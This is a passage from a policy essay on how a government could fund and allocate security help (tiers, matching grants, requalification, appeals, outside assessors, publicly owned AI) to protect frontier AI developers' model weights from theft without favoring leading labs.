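| 2 | A developer with a valuable secret method or a funded plan for a frontier model | Staff vetting, monitoring, help designing a secure cluster |
| 3 | A developer with a model better than any that a hostile state could build or download | Red teams that imitate a foreign service, classified intelligence |
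| 4 | A developer whose model could cause exceptional harm if stolen | Space in an SL5 facility |

Under these rules, the start-up described earlier, which has a much cheaper training method, would get second-tier help as soon as it could show reviewers that the method worked. It wouldn't need a large model, high revenue or a Navy subcontract.

Early help matters because developers can't add some defenses later. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to be able to switch on SL5 protection within six months of deciding they need it, but buildings and specialized hardware take years to prepare. They advise labs to approach chip makers while a chip's design can still change. A small developer that buys few chips has little influence over a company like Nvidia, so the government could negotiate security features on behalf of every buyer.

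Rosen and Covino want the NSA to extend its existing partnership with industry to frontier developers and the data centers that hold their weights. The partnership would be voluntary and cover threat detection and analysis. It would help entrants more if the NSA also admitted developers with a credible plan to reach the frontier.

But each extra recipient adds people who could leak sensitive methods. Suppose 20 employees at each developer learn a classified technique, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 6% with three developers and about 23% with 13. This is a good reason to keep the most sensitive techniques out of the first two tiers, even though some developers in those tiers might benefit from them.

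Published tiers would also help attackers choose targets. If the second tier started at 10^26 training operations, a spy would know that a developer at 9 × 10^25 probably had only basic help. Reviewers could reduce this risk by publishing the general conditions and keeping the names of second-tier developers secret.

### Matching grants that favor smaller firms

With a matching grant, the government pays part of the cost of a security project and the developer pays the rest. If the public share falls as the company grows, the design answers the complaint that taxpayers are paying to protect rich firms.

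Suppose the government pays 80% of security costs for developers with revenue below $1 billion and 10% for those above $10 billion. In the earlier example, a mandatory security standard cost an incumbent and an entrant $500 million each per year. The entrant would now pay $100 million, or 20% of its revenue, and the incumbent would pay $450 million, or 2.25%. The government would pay $450 million in total, compared with $1 billion if it covered the whole cost for both.

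A low match for large companies is fair to taxpayers, but without a mandate it may leave the most dangerous models poorly protected. The $300 million upgrade in these examples was worth only $100 million to the lab, although it was worth much more to the country. A lab considering only its own finances would refuse a 10% match, because it would still have to pay $270 million. It would accept only if the government paid more than $200 million, or two-thirds of the cost.

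The formula should reduce the public share gradually as a developer's revenue rises. If the share instead dropped from 80% to 40% at a revenue of $1 billion, a developer with a $100 million project would lose $40 million in aid by earning one dollar over that threshold. The formula should also count a parent company's revenue, so that a technology giant can't present its AI subsidiary as a small firm, and it should probably count money raised from investors.

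Matching grants also give labs a reason to propose work they were planning anyway. Requiring a project to go beyond the lab's existing plan would help, but reviewers would have to see the plan, and the lab could leave planned work out of it.

### Requalification

Officials may leave a selective program's list of recipients unchanged long after the threat has shifted. Periodic requalification ends support on a set date unless the developer qualifies again. A leader that has fallen behind then loses its priority for scarce help, and an entrant that has caught up can compete to replace it.

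The time between reviews should depend on the kind of help. Officials could review each year which developers get red teams and threat intelligence, because both are fairly easy to reassign. A developer in a secure data center would need a longer commitment, perhaps three years, because it couldn't plan a training run in a building it might have to leave in six months.

Removing a lab from the list can create a security gap. The lab may still hold older models that a hostile state can't match, and a spy could wait until the protection ends to steal them. The program should therefore keep protecting those models until they lose their value to an adversary, even if it doesn't help the lab protect new ones.

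Frequent renewals also give officials more opportunities to punish a company they are fighting with, as the Pentagon was with Anthropic. A rule could require officials to base renewal decisions only on changes in the threat, the developer's models and its compliance with security conditions. Officials could still find a pretext, but they would have to defend it.

### Criteria, reasons and appeals

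Procedural safeguards leave the choice of recipients with officials but make favoritism harder to hide. They are useful with almost any of these designs.

A support program could publish its criteria while keeping its tests secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that American export rules have long used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. De Mooy wants a similar arrangement for reviewing AI models, with a public screen based on computing power or capability, followed by a classified test. In a support program, a developer could tell from the public screen whether to apply, and the classified test would determine how much help it got.

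De Mooy also gives the example of August 2026, when roughly 100 organizations had access under the government's review process but officials had not published what qualified them. In drug approval, vehicle safety and environmental permitting, by contrast, the government uses some combination of published criteria, public comment and records that outsiders can eventually review, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*.

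For model reviews, De Mooy recommends a fixed set of possible decisions, a written explanation of each decision and an appeal to a different authority. The government could redact the explanation only where national security required it. In a support program, officials might have to choose between accepting an application, accepting it at a lower tier, postponing it to a stated date and refusing it. A lab would then know whether its application had failed because its model was too weak or because all the red teams were busy.

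Appeals take time, and each one exposes sensitive evidence to more people. A small panel of reviewers with clearances could limit how many people see it. The developer could also keep any existing basic help during the appeal, because its model would be vulnerable without protection.

De Mooy's proposal for model reviews sets a time limit, after which a developer may release its model unless the government invokes a legal power to stop it. A support program needs a different default, such as giving applicants threat warnings and free software if officials miss a 60-day deadline, but automatic access to classified tools would be too risky.

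### Outside assessors and a competition review

Criteria are less useful if only the agency that writes them can check whether a developer meets them. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed two changes to Executive Order 14409 that would address this problem in the review of frontier models.

The first design would bring in federally funded research and development centers, which do long-term technical work for the government. Candidates include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers would serve as third-party assessors of the government's standards for evaluating frontier AI, and cleared agencies would make the final decision.

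These centers already have secure facilities, technical staff and Pentagon contracts, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work. They don't rely on money from the developers they would assess, so they have less reason to please a lab. Because they depend on the government, they would protect better against capture by the labs than against political favor, unless Congress protected their funding and made them report to it directly.

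Under the other change, NIST would consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get early access to powerful models. The criteria would be based on what an organization does, so a regional power company could qualify because of the grid it runs, even if officials had never heard of it. The proposal is about access to models, but a security program could similarly assess developers by the secrets they hold and the harm the theft of those secrets would do, however well known they are.

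An extra assessor slows decisions and adds another place where secrets could leak. The Federation of American Scientists considers the added time and resources manageable because the centers already have contracts and facilities. That is plausible if the centers assess a few frontier models a year, but less so if 50 start-ups apply for help at once.

Private auditors could do some of the less sensitive work. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, funded by fees from companies that opt in, that would accredit auditors and assign them to developers. A lab then couldn't choose a lenient auditor. For security support, the fee would have to rise with company size, or a check meant to protect entrants would add to their fixed costs.

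A competition agency could also review the program before the government pays out any money. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that governments should balance competition rules with AI safety and create specific ways for labs to cooperate without undermining competition policy. A review would apply the same balancing to the government's own choices. The agency would assess which developers the program would disadvantage, whether a more open design would protect the models equally well, and how the program could affect chip supply.

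Britain's Subsidy Advice Unit already does something like this, although public authorities can ignore its advice. An American version could require officials to respond to the review in writing before paying anyone. The obvious reviewer is the Federal Trade Commission, but its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the White House's Super Intelligence Force. If that group helped choose recipients, Ferguson would be reviewing his own program, so the Justice Department or an auditor that reports to Congress might be a better choice.

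### Publicly owned AI

A more radical way to avoid subsidizing private labs is for the government to develop AI itself. Sitaraman and Pascal propose public data centers and models, and want the government to organize public data and hire many more AI experts to build them.

They consider existing federal programs too small and too dependent on the industry. The National AI Research Resource, for example, gives researchers computing power, some of it from the dominant AI companies. AI Now Institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes a stricter rule for federal land, allowing data centers there only if they are publicly owned and serve public research. This would probably keep commercial labs out of a secure facility built there.

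Public AI addresses the complaint that taxpayers pay while shareholders gain, and it gives the government an alternative if it has a dispute with a supplier. But if the government built its own frontier model without improving security at the private labs, their models would be no safer and spies would have another target.

A public lab would also be expensive. The White House once requested $455 million for the Energy Department's AI initiative, which is less than 1% of the $50 billion that OpenAI has committed to spend on computing in 2026. A public lab with that budget could test security tools and advise officials, but it couldn't compete with the leading AI labs.

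In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, who works in the AI infrastructure business, thinks staffing would be the biggest obstacle to public AI. Lockwood dismisses the idea that the government can find "more affordable mission-driven staff" in a field where companies pay so much. Lockwood also objects to duplicating the industry's enormous infrastructure when the Energy Department and the National Science Foundation already get good results from partnerships. For instance, the contractor UT-Battelle runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory for the government.

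The staffing problem is serious but perhaps not prohibitive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new federally funded center that could compete with industry for staff while staying independent of commercial interests. Flexible hiring would help recruit a staff of a few hundred, which is enough to check the labs' security claims, but it's less clear that it would help the government match several frontier labs at once.

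A single national project would go further than a public option, because it could replace private frontier development. If it did, it would end favoritism among private labs mainly by ending competition among them. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) warns that such a project could damage national security more than the status quo if it weren't cautious and secure enough. It could also use so much computing power that nobody else could train a frontier model. Belfield expects that an allied project that absorbed the private ones, leaving one frontier project instead of perhaps four, would be more bureaucratic and might stifle different approaches.

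### Dividing $1 billion

Suppose 25 American developers have something that a hostile state would want to steal: three leaders, ten serious entrants and 12 smaller firms. With invented figures, a government might divide $1 billion among them like this:

| Use of the money | Cost | Developers covered | Spending per developer | Left unprotected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to leaders | $450 million | 3 | $150 million | Leaders, if a state makes them its top priority |
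| Shared pilot facility | $350 million | 5 | $70 million | Training runs, and models without a place |
| Open security research | $80 million | 25 | Not divided, since all can use it | Firms without engineers to install it |
| Direct help for entrants | $120 million | 10 | $12 million | Entrants, if a capable state targets them |

The 12 smaller firms get only the open research. The pilot runs trained models but can't train new ones, because a full-scale SL5 data center would cost many times the entire budget.

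None of this buys SL5 protection. Thiergart and colleagues assume that the most capable attackers might spend up to $1 billion on an operation, as much as the whole program's budget. A defender doesn't have to match an attacker's budget, but $150 million per leader would leave large gaps unless the leaders also spent a lot of their own money.

The rules for the shared facility largely determine whom the program favors. If the three leaders take three of the five places and entrants take two, the leaders get $660 million of the $1 billion and the entrants get $260 million. If entrants take all five places, the leaders get $450 million and the entrants get $470 million. The budget is the same in both cases, so looking only at the grants would miss much of the favoritism.

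Moving money from leaders to entrants changes the entrants' budgets much more than the leaders'. A transfer of $60 million would cut each leader's grant by 13%, from $150 million to $130 million, and raise each entrant's help by 50%, from $12 million to $18 million.

Whether entrants should get that money depends on how much harm a theft from one of them would do. Suppose a theft from a leader would cost the country $20 billion, and a $150 million grant cuts the yearly chance of theft by three percentage points. The grant prevents an expected loss of $600 million, or $4 for every dollar spent. Suppose also that a $12 million grant cuts an entrant's yearly chance of theft by ten points, because the entrant starts with weak defenses. The entrant's grant is then the better investment only if a theft from the entrant would cost the country more than $480 million.

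An entrant whose weights resemble those of a free model might be far below that figure, and one with a secret training method might be far above it. Officials should therefore examine what each entrant has before dividing the money equally.

Giving all the money to the leaders would raise each of their grants to $333 million but leave the other 22 developers with nothing. Giving it all to entrants and open research would do more for competition, but protection for the country's most dangerous models would depend on whatever security the leaders chose to buy. The mixed program avoids both extremes, though some of its money would go to firms that a determined state could still steal from.

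### Which design for which aim

The best design depends on what the government most wants to achieve.

| Aim | Most suitable design | Main cost in security |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the most dangerous models soon | Top-tier help for a short list, with requalification | Second-tier developers become easier targets |
| Keep entry open | Open technology, early tiers and generous matches for small firms | Money and sensitive methods spread more widely |
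| Give developers access to defenses they can't build | A shared facility on equal terms | Several valuable models in one place |
| Limit capture by leading labs | Outside assessors | Slower decisions and more people with access |
| Limit political favor | Public criteria, written reasons and appeals | Attackers learn something about who has help |
| Reduce dependence on private labs | Publicly owned AI | Another valuable target to defend |

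A government can combine these designs, but some conflicts would remain. The leading labs usually have the models that would do the most harm if stolen, so a program that directs support to where the threat is greatest will often help the firms that need money least.

Wide eligibility also conflicts with tight security. A defense that depends on secrecy gets weaker as more people learn how it works, and expert red teams are scarce.

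A program cannot be both fully predictable and fully secret, because a spy can learn something from any rule clear enough for an entrant to predict whether it will get protection.

Government help creates a dependence that no procedure can entirely remove. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies could cooperate with governments on oversight in return for privileged access to resources, including protected data centers, emergency power and priority response during security incidents. A lab that came to rely on all three would find it hard to refuse an unreasonable government request, even if it could appeal.
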